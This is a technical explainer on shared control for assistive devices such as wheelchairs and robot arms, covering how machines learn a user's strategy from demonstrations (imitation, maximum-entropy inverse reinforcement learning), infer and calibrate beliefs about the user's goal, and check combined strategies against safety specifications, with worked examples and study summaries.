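# Learning Human Strategies for Shared Control, and Keeping the Combination Safe

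## What is shared control, and what does the machine have to learn?

In shared control, a person and a machine both influence the commands carried out by one device, such as a wheelchair, robot arm, drone or car. It can help people who need a powered wheelchair but cannot work a joystick. Many of them steer with a sip-and-puff interface, a straw that measures the pressure of their breath. *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces* describes the usual scheme, which has four commands: a strong puff drives the chair forward, a strong sip drives it backward, a weak puff turns it right, and a weak sip turns it left. The user has to produce two clearly different levels of pressure and sustain them.

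Errors are common. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) note in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* that breath is hard to regulate, that fatigue and stress make it harder, and that saliva collects in the straw. According to Nejati Javaremi, Sinaga and colleagues (2022) in *The Interface Usage Skills Test*, many people who would benefit from a powered wheelchair don't use one because they can't control the interface well enough.

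One remedy is to let the machine drive. There are many arrangements between that and leaving everything to the user, and engineers have drawn up several scales for them. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes the best known, which goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and runs from 1, where a human makes all the decisions, to 10, where a computer does. Car makers use a scale from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) places shared control at the intermediate levels, where the automation has to recognise when to step in and when to defer.

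Researchers differ on whether "shared control" and "shared autonomy" mean the same thing. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee et al., 2025) treats "shared autonomy" as the newer name for shared control. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng et al., 2025) uses "shared control" when the user drives and "shared autonomy" when the software decides when to act. Shared control in the broad sense covers both arrangements.

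### Ways of sharing, and reasons for it

Farhadi and colleagues list four ways to divide control. Designers can fix in advance who controls what, or let control switch between person and machine at set moments. They can also split the movement, so that the person positions a robot hand while the machine sets its grip, or blend the two commands continuously into one. In a blend, the human weight, b, is the person's share of the combined command, from 0 to 1, so b = 1 leaves the person in full control. (Farhadi and colleagues instead use α for the machine's share, which is 1 − b.) Switching is the special case in which b takes only the values 0 and 1, as Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*.

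Real devices do not always fit one of these categories. With the robot arm that Styler and colleagues tested, the user steers roughly towards an object with a joystick, then taps a circle on a touchscreen to have the software carry out the delicate part. The home robot in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) follows a planned path only while the user keeps signalling "forward", and if the user turns against the planned direction, the user's command overrides the plan. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) vary the weight given to the operator's input. The operator's joystick dominates while the robot's estimate of the target is uncertain, and the robot takes over gradually as one target becomes much more probable than the rest.

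The case for all of these is that they divide the labour. The machine contributes precision and information that the person lacks, such as the distance to an obstacle behind the chair, and the person chooses the goal. Farhadi and colleagues want the human to lead because autonomous systems often lack common sense and a grasp of what people value. There is also a medical reason to keep the person involved. Xi and Shino (2020) warn in *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* that relying too heavily on automatic driving can erode the physical abilities a user still has.

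In *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people without impairments took the same powered wheelchair through a narrow corridor, zigzagging between eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. Each person completed the course twice by joystick, twice with the chair in full control and twice with shared control. In total, there were 27 collisions by joystick, 158 under full autonomy and 18 under shared control. Participants used the joystick 61% of the time when driving manually and 14% when sharing control, and average completion time fell from 92 seconds with manual driving to about 73 with shared control. Full autonomy and shared control used much the same route planner, so a modest amount of human correction made up for a poor autopilot. The evidence that shared control is safer than manual driving is much weaker, because the difference in collisions was not statistically significant.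 Every participant also did the manual runs first and the shared runs last, when they had had more practice.

For people with severe impairments the gain can be larger. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a single paralysed participant controlled a robot arm with brain signals. The participant could not complete a pick-and-place task unaided, but succeeded 93% of the time with an AI copilot.

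Styler and colleagues worked with twelve power-wheelchair users on two kitchen tasks. Participants opened a cabinet door in only 39% of trials under manual control, but in over 90% with the shared system. Median workload, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from about 40 to 23 in one task and from 50 to 25 in the other. Manual control did worse even though participants used it second, after they had practised with the shared system. Still, only six of the twelve preferred the shared system. Five preferred the joystick, often because it gave them a greater sense of control, and one had no preference. Designing only for success rates would miss this. Cubuktepe and colleagues include the preference for control in their mathematics by looking for assistance that changes the person's behaviour as little as the safety requirements allow.

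### Intent, behaviour and the learned human strategy

To help without taking over, the machine needs information about the person, and three things are easy to confuse here. Intent is what the person wants to happen. Behaviour is what the machine can register of the person's actions, which is the commands that arrive through the interface. The learned human strategy is the machine's model of how the person acts, which engineers estimate from recorded behaviour.

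Suppose a sip-and-puff wheelchair user wants to go through a door on the left. The correct command is a weak sip, but the user is tired and sips too hard. The chair registers a command to reverse, so the user's behaviour doesn't match their intent. A machine that treats the command as the intent will help the user reverse.

Gopinath and colleagues model how a person's intention becomes a signal in three steps. The person chooses an action for the device, recalls which breath produces it, and then produces the breath, which may differ from the one intended. Each step has its own probabilities, and they measured two of the steps separately in ten participants. In one task they showed a picture of an action and asked for the matching breath. In the other they named a breath, such as "soft puff", and recorded what the sensor picked up. Some of the difficulty comes from the interface rather than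 the person. When they limited a joystick and a set of head-operated switches to the same narrow range of commands as the straw, people performed worse with both.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe a learned model of the human's strategy as the automation's "working hypothesis" about how the human will respond, and that hypothesis can be false. Even a correct model may lack information the designer needs. It might correctly predict that this user will signal "backward" one time in ten at the door, but contain nothing about where the user wanted to go. Such a prediction is useful for judging danger, but it does not reveal whether a particular "backward" command was a mistake.

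### Describing the task: states, actions and chances

Many engineers model the device and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) gives the example of a wheelchair that has to cross a room to the exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves around. The model divides the room into a grid, and each state records the positions of the chair and the cleaner. The actions are the moves the chair can make. For each action in each state, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend partly on how the cleaner tends to move, which the designers have measured beforehand but the user does not know. The user may therefore pick the obvious short route and run a high risk of a crash.

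Formally, an MDP consists of a set of states S, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function P, where P(s, α, s′) is the probability that action α in state s leads to state s′. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) extends the state to include who currently holds the initiative and how responsive the human is, and proves that the result is still a standard MDP.

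An MDP leaves the choice of action open. A strategy, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule σ that gives the probability σ(s, α) of taking each action α in every state s. A deterministic strategy always takes the same action in a given state, while a randomised one chooses among actions according to their probabilities. Jansen and colleagues describe people with randomised strategies because a user who is tired, confused or working with an unreliable interface will not give the same command every time. Their strategies are also memoryless, meaning that the probabilities depend only on the current state. This restricts which human behaviour they can describe. For example, they cannot capture someone driving worse after twenty minutes unless the designer makes fatigue part of the state.

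Once a strategy settles how often each action occurs, only chance remains. What is left is a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no choices. The probability of moving from s to s′ in this induced Markov chain is

P_σ(s, s′) = Σ_α σ(s, α) · P(s, α, s′),

which adds up, over all available actions α, the chance that the strategy picks the action times the chance that the action then leads to s′.

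A specification is a precise requirement on such a chain. It may limit the probability of something bad ("the chance of ever reaching a crash state is at most 0.01"), require a minimum probability of something good ("reach the exit without a crash with probability at least 0.7"), or cap the expected value of a quantity such as the energy or time a journey takes. Once a strategy is fixed, a computer can check whether the single resulting chain meets the specification, whereas without a strategy, a claim that the device meets it has to hold for every possible way of choosing actions, including the most reckless.

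### A five-state example

Jansen and colleagues give an example with five states, s0 to s4, that is small enough to work through by hand. The device starts in s0, and s2 is the bad state. In s0 the device can take action a, which leads to s1 with probability 0.6, or b, which leads there with probability 0.4. In s1 it can take action c, which leads to s2 with probability 0.6, or d, which leads there with probability 0.4. Otherwise the device stops in s3 or s4, which are safe. The specification is that the probability of reaching s2 must be at most 0.21.

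The only way to reach s2 is through s1, so the risk is the probability of reaching s1 multiplied by the probability of then moving from s1 to s2. Someone who always takes a and then c has a risk of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Always taking b and then d gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A uniform strategy, which picks each action half the time, reaches s1 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. It moves from s1 to s2 with the same probability, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

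| Strategy | Chance of reaching s1 | Chance of s2 from s1 | Chance of reaching s2 | At most 0.21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | No |
| Uniform choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| a, then d | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | No |
| b, then c | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | No |
| b, then d | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Yes |

The MDP violates the specification because at least one strategy does. But a safe strategy exists, so assistance can aim for one. No strategy gets the risk below 0.16, so if the limit were 0.15, no helper could satisfy the specification.

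The device and its surroundings are the same in every row of the table. Only the chooser differs, and that can change whether the risk is within the limit, so the machine has to learn something about the person. Suppose a user knows that b and d are the better actions but may slip at each step. If the user slips one time in ten, the risk is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18, and the user is safe enough alone. If the user slips one time in three, the risk is about 0.22, just over the limit. An engineer has to be able to tell these two users apart to know whether either of them needs help.

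### From recordings to a checked result

Users cannot supply these probabilities directly, because a realistic MDP has far too many states and people are bad at judging chances, as Cubuktepe and colleagues observe. Engineers instead record the states people meet and the commands they give as they carry out the task, often in a simulator. Each such record is called a demonstration. Recordings can lack actions that are rare and dangerous, which is one reason Hajnorouzi and colleagues queried a simulated driver instead of collecting logs from real ones.

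The engineers learn a human strategy from the demonstrations. Jansen and colleagues do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the rewards or costs that would explain the observed behaviour. The user's goal may have changed since the strategy was learned, so a machine that serves several possible goals must also infer the current one. In the experiment by Genua and colleagues, the operator wanted one of six objects, and the robot began by giving all six the same probability.

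Next the machine combines its own command with the person's. The rule that produces the machine's command is the assistance strategy, and merging it with the human strategy gives the combined strategy, which the device follows. The last step is to check the combined strategy against the specification. Jansen and colleagues do this at design time, before person and machine drive together, because it takes a lot of computation. While the chair is moving, the machine only has to mix the commands, which takes little computation. The check uses the learned human strategy in place of the real user, so the guarantee holds only as far as the user behaves like the model.

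## How is a person's strategy learned from demonstrations?

Engineers have two main ways to turn recordings into a model of a person's strategy. In imitation, they estimate the probability of each action directly from what the person did. In inverse reinforcement learning, they estimate a reward function that would explain the person's choices, then calculate how someone with that reward function would act. Both methods give a probability for each action in each state. They differ most in states the person never visited in the recordings, and assistance can easily take a device into such states.

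### Imitation

The simplest form of imitation is counting. If a wheelchair user has been in state s forty times and commanded "left" on thirty of those occasions, the estimate of σ(s, left) is 0.75. In general,

σ(s, α) = N(s, α) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of recorded visits to s and N(s, α) is the number of those visits on which the person gave command α. Counting requires no theory of what the person wants and no model of how the device moves. It does require a lot of data, because every state has its own count, and in a state with no visits the formula gives 0/0.

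To fill the gaps, engineers often train a neural network to predict the person's next command from the current state, a method called behaviour cloning. The network outputs a command for any state, but the data don't support its predictions far from the recorded states. *Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors can also build up. A slightly wrong command leads to a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where the next prediction is worse, and the device may end up somewhere hazardous.

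Changes in the task also make a strategy harder to learn. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a road closure, which can change the turns a driver makes throughout a city. A method that learns the probability of each turn directly has to learn a new set of probabilities for every destination and every closure, with very little data for each.

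### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on a person's costs changing less than their commands do. A driver who dislikes sharp left turns probably still dislikes them after a road closes, so an engineer who knows the driver's costs can calculate a likely route on the new map. The method can also give a reasoned prediction in an unvisited state, provided that the state is made up of familiar features whose costs can be inferred from the recordings. In exchange, the engineer has to supply more: a model of how actions change the state, a list of the things that might matter to the person, and enough computing power to solve a planning problem repeatedly.

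Ziebart and colleagues introduced the standard method, which starts with features, countable properties that might make a path attractive or unattractive. For a wheelchair, these could be the number of cells travelled and the number of risky cells entered. If f(ζ) is the list of feature counts for a path ζ, and θ lists one cost per feature, then the cost of the path is the weighted sum θ · f(ζ).

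Next, the engineer averages the feature counts over all the demonstrations and looks for a probability distribution over paths with the same averages. If the person's real costs are a weighted sum of these features, any such distribution has the same average cost as the person's own behaviour, whatever the weights are. But many distributions fit. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This choice adds no preference between paths beyond what the averages require. Solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximising under constraints, gives

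P(ζ) = exp(−θ · f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−θ · f) over all paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers turn out to be the costs θ. Two paths with the same cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

It remains to find the numbers in θ. The engineer picks the costs that make the recorded paths as probable as possible, and improves them in small steps. For weights written as rewards, the slope of the log-probability is simply the observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. Costs are negative rewards, so the sign flips:

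new θ = old θ + step size × (expected counts − observed counts).

If the model's paths enter more risky cells than the person's did, the algorithm raises the penalty for entering a risky cell. It stops when the model's counts match the person's.

The expected counts are hard to compute by listing paths, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a shortcut, soft value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the task. Writing c(s, α) for the cost of an action and leaving out any discount for later costs, it repeats three calculations:

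Q(s, α) = −c(s, α) + Σ_s′ P(s, α, s′) · V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ_α exp Q(s, α)

σ(s, α) = exp(Q(s, α) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action and continuing from there, and V is the value of being in a state. Because V is the logarithm of a sum, every action influences it, whereas in ordinary planning V would be the value of the best action. The third line gives the randomised strategy σ. The engineer then runs σ forwards from the initial state to find how often it visits each state, adds up the features, and adjusts θ. After the last adjustment, σ is the learned human strategy.

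Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, and the features were 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The model was given the start and end of trips held back from training, and the route it rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route on average. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The gain is modest, and in almost half of the trips the model's route still differed from the driver's over more than a tenth of the distance.

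### When the outcome of an action is random

The roads in the taxi study were deterministic, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the road to the left. In a room with a wandering vacuum cleaner, the same action can lead to different outcomes, and the 2008 method handles this kind of chance only approximately. Gleave and Toyer show that the approximation can predict risk-seeking behaviour, because it treats people as if they could choose how chance events turn out.

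Suppose one route always has a penalty of 2, while a shortcut has no penalty half the time and a penalty of 10 the other half. The shortcut's average penalty is 5, so a sensible person would usually avoid it. The 2008 method averages the exponentials of the values rather than the values themselves, so it gives the shortcut a value of ln(0.5 · e⁰ + 0.5 · e⁻¹⁰), or about −0.69, and predicts that people take it 79% of the time. The prediction would still be 79% if the larger penalty were a million instead of 10.

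The soft value iteration formulas above use the ordinary average and give 5%. They belong to the causal version of the method, which Ziebart developed later. "Causal" means that each action may depend only on what has happened so far, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The entropy in this version counts only the randomness in the person's choices. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this removes the older version's bonus for heading into highly unpredictable states. The causal version is therefore the better choice for a wheelchair among moving obstacles.

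### Two routes and one record

Even a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly can leave the person's costs unknown. Suppose a wheelchair user crosses a room by one of two routes. The short route has 4 cells, one of them risky because a door opens onto it, and the long route has 6 cells and no risk. The user takes the short route 70% of the time.

Let c be the cost of travelling one cell and r the extra cost of the risky cell. The short route costs 4c + r and the long one 6c, so the model makes the short route exp(2c − r) times as likely as the long one. To match the record, this ratio has to be 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, which gives

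2c − r = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847.

The record gives only one equation for the two unknown costs, c and r, so different pairs of values fit it equally well. For example, c = 0.424 and r = 0 describe someone who does not mind the risk at all, while c = 1 and r = 1.153 describe someone who dislikes the risky cell more than an extra cell of travel.

Now suppose somebody moves a table and the long route shrinks to 5 cells. The ratio becomes exp(c − r), and the two descriptions disagree:

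| Cost per cell (c) | Extra cost of the risky cell (r) | Short route taken, long route 6 cells | Short route taken, long route 5 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.424 | 0 | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.153 | 70% | 46% |
| 0.339 | −0.169 | 70% | 62% |

The step-by-step procedure arrives at the third row if both costs start at zero. At first the model takes each route half the time, so its routes average 5 in length and 0.5 risky cells. The user's routes average 4.6 and 0.7. The procedure therefore raises the cost of length and lowers the cost of risk below zero, ending with costs that describe someone who slightly enjoys danger. If the engineer forbids negative costs, the same procedure stops at the first row. The record gives no reason to prefer either answer, and an engineer who checks only the quality of the fit will not notice a problem.

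Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that the exact weights can't be recovered. Some of this ambiguity is harmless; for example, multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best route unchanged. But Gleave and Toyer warn that other differences do change the best behaviour, perhaps only in states that never appeared in the demonstrations. This is a serious weakness, because the main attraction of inverse reinforcement learning is its ability to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

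More varied recordings help. If the engineer also watches the user in the rearranged room, the new frequency gives a second equation, for c − r, and the two equations together determine both costs. Asking the user to compare routes can also resolve the ambiguity, though Gleave and Toyer note that it takes more mental effort. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead assigns probabilities to a range of possible costs. This better represents the uncertainty the data leave, but when Gleave and Toyer wrote, researchers had made it work only in fairly simple environments.

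### Noisy rationality

The exponential in these formulas expresses an assumption about people called noisy rationality. It holds that people choose better actions more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in the action's value:

σ(s, α) ∝ exp(λ · value of α in s).

The number λ describes how consistent the person is. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Maximum-entropy methods usually have no separate λ, because scaling the costs has the same effect. Doubling both costs in the two-route example raises the share of short trips from 70% to 84%.

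Researchers disagree about which value belongs in the formula. One option is the value of an action if the person acts perfectly afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues object with an example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same road. With that value, the formula gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities can change on the return trip. Their method gives each route a third. It also did slightly better on the taxi data, matching 78.8% of the distance compared with 77.3%. But giving equally good routes equal probability can also mislead. An open floor divided into cells has dozens of equally short zigzags across it. Together they make crossing the floor look much more likely than using a corridor of the same length, although a person would probably think of them as one route.

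Engineers can learn a randomised strategy from imperfect recordings because it allows for tiredness, unreliable interfaces and partial knowledge. If a model allowed only the best action in each state, a single slip in the recordings would contradict it. Gleave and Toyer explain that noisy rationality gives every recording some probability, so engineers can treat poor choices as random mistakes. Randomness also makes commands easier to combine. Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that there is no single command between "up" from the user and "right" from the machine, but two sets of probabilities can always be averaged.

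Cubuktepe and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to compute a separate strategy for each of five people steering a simulated wheelchair and three people directing simulated drones. They assumed that each participant was trying to satisfy the specification, which is reasonable for volunteers who have just heard the instructions but less so for someone at home pursuing their own goals. Noisy rationality also describes consistent mistakes poorly. If a user's weak sips nearly always register as strong ones, the method will infer that the user prefers to reverse.

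### Learning without a list of tasks

Many assistive robots start with a list of goals and infer which one the user wants, but the user will eventually want something that isn't on the list. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) presents a method for robot arms that needs no list. It relies on people repeating the tasks that matter to them, such as opening the fridge.

SARI has three neural networks. The first, an encoder, compresses the user's commands so far into a short list of numbers, z, representing the task. It learns to do this without task labels. The second takes z and the arm's current state and produces the machine's command. Jonnavittula and colleagues train these two together on snippets of past interactions, minimising the squared difference between the predicted command and the user's next command. This imitates the user without modelling the user's costs. The encoder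 receives only the user's commands, because otherwise the robot's own movement towards a goal would count as evidence that the user wanted to go there.

The third part, a discriminator, estimates whether the current behaviour resembles anything in the recordings. Jonnavittula and colleagues distort the recorded paths to create examples of unfamiliar behaviour. A high discriminator output gives the machine a larger share of the combined command, while a low output moves the human weight b towards 1, where the user steers alone. After some interactions, the engineers add the new recordings to the data and retrain all three networks.

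Ten people without disabilities took part in the first user study. For two goals the robot already knew, SARI reduced the time they spent steering by about as much as a conventional method that chose from a list of goals. The participants then taught the robot two new tasks, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer. After six repetitions of the drawer task, they spent a significantly smaller share of the time steering than they did without help. Learning the new tasks did not noticeably worsen the robot's performance on the old ones. In a demonstration of the conventional method, the robot kept pulling towards a notepad next to the drawer, and the user and robot ended in deadlock.

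The second study compared SARI with CASA, which learns a cost function for each task by inverse reinforcement learning. Ten other people used the robot to drop a lemon into a pan, pour from a soup can and stir with a spatula. On tasks the robot had already learned, participants steered for a smaller share of the time with SARI than with CASA, and the robot worked against them less often. On new tasks, SARI handed control back to the participant, while CASA's share of control stayed close to 0.6, the maximum the experiment allowed. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI. Training each model took less than ten minutes with SARI and more than eight hours with CASA.

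This does not establish that imitation beats inverse reinforcement learning in general, because the two systems also differ in how they recognise a task and when they return control to the user. Much of CASA's difficulty came from mistaking new tasks for old ones. To save time, Jonnavittula and colleagues trained both systems on expert demonstrations rather than the participants' own, so the second study did not test how well SARI learns an individual's habits. The evidence from the intended users is even thinner, coming from one disabled participant who regularly operates robot arms. That person controlled the robot over a video link, completed six trials in total across three methods, and had to steer less with SARI.

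SARI also has trouble with similar tasks. In simulation, its accuracy held steady as the number of goals rose to 20, but its performance fell as the number of skills rose to eight. These skills, such as pushing a bowl and stabbing a piece of fruit, pass through similar states. Jonnavittula and colleagues calculated how far off target the arm could settle if SARI treated a new goal as a familiar one. With the machine's share of control capped at 0.6, the error can be up to 60% of the distance between the goals. For a cup 10 cm from a familiar object, that is 6 cm, enough to miss the cup.

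### Learning from a few minutes of data

Researchers have recently tried to reduce the amount of recording needed. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a model of the user from less than five minutes of remote control, without training a network. The model finds the few recorded commands closest to the current one and picks one at random, favouring the closest. It then replays a short stretch of what the person did next, adding small disturbances for variety. A machine assistant practises with this simulated person thousands of times and learns to add small corrections to the person's commands.

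Because the model reuses real commands, its behaviour always stays close to the person's. To test whether this matters, Sha and colleagues trained a second assistant with a behaviour-cloned model of the user, also based on less than five minutes of data. They scored progress on each task from 0 to 1 in 1,000 simulated trials. In the peg-insertion task, the cloned user scored 0.71 alone but 0.40 with the assistant trained with it. It scored 0.83 with the assistant trained on replayed commands. So a poor model of the person can produce an assistant that is worse than none, even for a user who behaves exactly like the model. The cloned model might have done much better with hours of recordings, so the result applies mainly when data are scarce.

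Sixteen people also tried the replay-trained assistant on a real robot arm. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Success rates rose in all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading. Sha and colleagues list as a limitation that the method assumes people steer the same way with help as without it.

Liu and colleagues handle differences between users by adding random noise to an expert's recorded movements, so that the robot learns to recognise the same intention in many styles of movement rather than learning each person's habits. In tests with eleven people, operators who had practised for 30 minutes succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 49% using an earlier shared-control method and 38% with no help. With almost no noise, the robot learned the demonstrator's personal style and did badly with other people, while too much noise obscured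 the intention. Users had to show the robot part of the movement and then let it finish alone, and they felt safer when they steered it entirely by themselves. Untrained users whose movements differed greatly from the expert's could still confuse the robot.

Some researchers begin with weak assistance and improve it through use. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a system by Tao and colleagues that learns first from simulated movements and then from interactions with real users. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) explains that such methods use the early assistance to collect better demonstrations, learn from them, and gradually give the machine more to do.

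However, better demonstrations of a task are not always more informative about the person. Sha and colleagues trained a fully autonomous robot on recordings from their gear task. When trained on recordings of people working unaided, it inserted the gear in 1 of 20 attempts. When trained on the same number of assisted recordings, it succeeded in 11 of 20. The assisted recordings were smoother and more consistent, which makes them good for learning the task, but they lack many of the slips and corrections an engineer would need to learn how that person steers alone.

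## How does the machine infer what the person wants now?

A learned strategy describes a person's habits, but the same user may want a cup now and the telephone a minute later. The machine can't observe the current goal directly, so it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate goal, and updates it after every command.

### Updating the belief

The revision follows Bayes' rule. Let p(g) be the probability that the machine currently gives to goal g, and let σ_g be the strategy the person would follow if g were their goal. When the person gives command α in state s,

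new p(g) ∝ σ_g(s, α) × old p(g),

and the machine then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A goal gains probability if the command is more likely under that goal than under the others. Designers usually take σ_g from noisy rationality, so they need a way to score each command against each goal, and a value for λ, the person's consistency.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely at first, and the user commands "left" with probability 0.7 if the goal is A and 0.4 if it is B. Each "left" multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The probability of A rises to 64% after one "left", 75% after two and 84% after three. A "right" has probability 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B, so it halves the odds.

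This rule works badly when people change their minds. After twenty lefts, the user would have to command "right" seventeen times to make B the more probable goal. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, add a small chance, which they set to 0.1, that the goal changes between updates. Before each update, the machine shifts a little probability from every goal to the others. In the example, three lefts then give A 79% instead of 84%, and no number of lefts can raise it above 87.5%. But two rights are enough to put B ahead, even after twenty lefts.

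### Calibration

The 84% figure depends on 0.7 and 0.4 being right for this user. If the user has a tremor and the true figures are 0.55 and 0.45, three lefts justify a probability of only 65%. A machine using the wrong figures still ranks A first, but it will be wrong 35% of the time rather than the 16% implied by its belief. A belief is calibrated if goals given a probability of 84% turn out to be the person's goal 84% of the time.

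Calibration matters because designers use the belief to decide how much the machine should help. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable goals, and their robot arm gives no help until that gap exceeds 30 percentage points. After three lefts, the gap is 29 points with the user's true figures, so the arm should not help. With the wrong figures, the gap is 69 points, and the arm starts pulling towards A.

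Engineers can score a belief by its log-loss, the average of −ln p(g) for the goal the person really had. Lower is better, and on average the calibrated probability gets the lowest score. A machine that ignores the commands and always answers 50% scores 0.69. After three lefts, the scores in the example are:

| Figures the machine uses | User's true figures | Belief in A | Justified belief | Average log-loss |
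|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 84% | 84% | 0.44 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 65% | 84% | 0.53 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 65% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 84% | 65% | 0.77 |

Here, a machine that underestimates how much a command reveals wastes some information but still does better than one that ignores the user. If it overestimates how much the command reveals, it does worse than if it had ignored the user.

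Under noisy rationality, λ controls these figures. Halving λ turns 0.7 and 0.4 into about 0.60 and 0.45, and three lefts then give A a probability of 71%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) notes that researchers have often left λ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or have fixed it by rule of thumb. It also points out that good demonstrations are easier to give in some tasks and through some interfaces than in others, which is a reason to let λ vary.

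### Fitting λ to each user

Jain and Argall began with a single value of λ, fitted to pilot data, for all 12 people in their study. The participants had no disabilities and steered a robot arm by joystick. For each candidate goal, the software worked out which way the arm should move and scored the user's command by its angle from that direction. It combined this score with the arm's distance from each goal.

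The researchers also tested how hard the problem is for people. Each participant watched the arm replay 30 movements that an expert had steered, in scenes with two to four possible goals, and named the goal as early as they could. The software identified the right goal for more of the time than the participants did, partly because they often answered that they were not sure.

In *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, Jain (2019) then fitted λ separately for each user, choosing the value that gave the lowest log-loss on a recording of that user doing a training task without help. The study included 24 people without motor impairments and six with them: four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a joystick and half used a sip-and-puff interface. After the training task, participants fetched objects,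 poured and put things in a dish rack. In some trials they switched goals partway and pressed a button when they did so.

A user's own λ predicted their goals significantly better than values fitted to other users. The fitted values were higher for the joystick than for sip-and-puff, as expected. But among the six users with impairments, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick, even though it can carry more information. Jain suggests that limited hand movement or tremor made the joystick signals noisier. With only three people on each interface, this evidence is tentative, but it is a reason not to choose λ by interface type alone.

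Jain compared each user's λ with those of other individuals, not with a single value fitted to all users, so the comparison doesn't show how much a personal λ improves on a good shared one. It also measured prediction, not whether a personal λ made the help better. Participants finished tasks faster with help and switched less often between the arm's control modes, but they always did the unaided trials first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

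Jain also found that scoring the arm's whole path so far worked best when users kept to one goal, but this method could not recover when they switched. The method that included a probability of switching goals recovered quickly, especially when it used the commands as well as the distances.

### Acting before the goal is certain

Many systems wait until one goal is probable enough and then help the user reach it. The wait can be long in a cluttered scene. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach with a robot arm that people steered to pick up a bite of food with a fork. An average of 29.4 seconds passed before one goal was probable enough for the system to help, and it was helping for only 31% of the time.

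Their alternative relies on the fact that some actions are useful whatever the person wants. For example, if cups A and B stand side by side at the far end of a table, moving forward brings the arm closer to both. In the table below, the second and third columns give invented figures for the seconds left in the task, and the last three give their average for different strengths of belief that the person wants A.

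| Machine's next action | If the user wants A | If the user wants B | Belief in A 50% | Belief in A 65% | Belief in A 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards A | 8 | 14 | 11 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Move forward | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Moving forward beats waiting even when the machine has no information about which cup the user wants. Turning towards A is best only when A's probability exceeds 83%. The overconfident machine from the earlier example, which assigns a probability of 84% when 65% is justified, therefore turns too soon and adds about a second to the average time.

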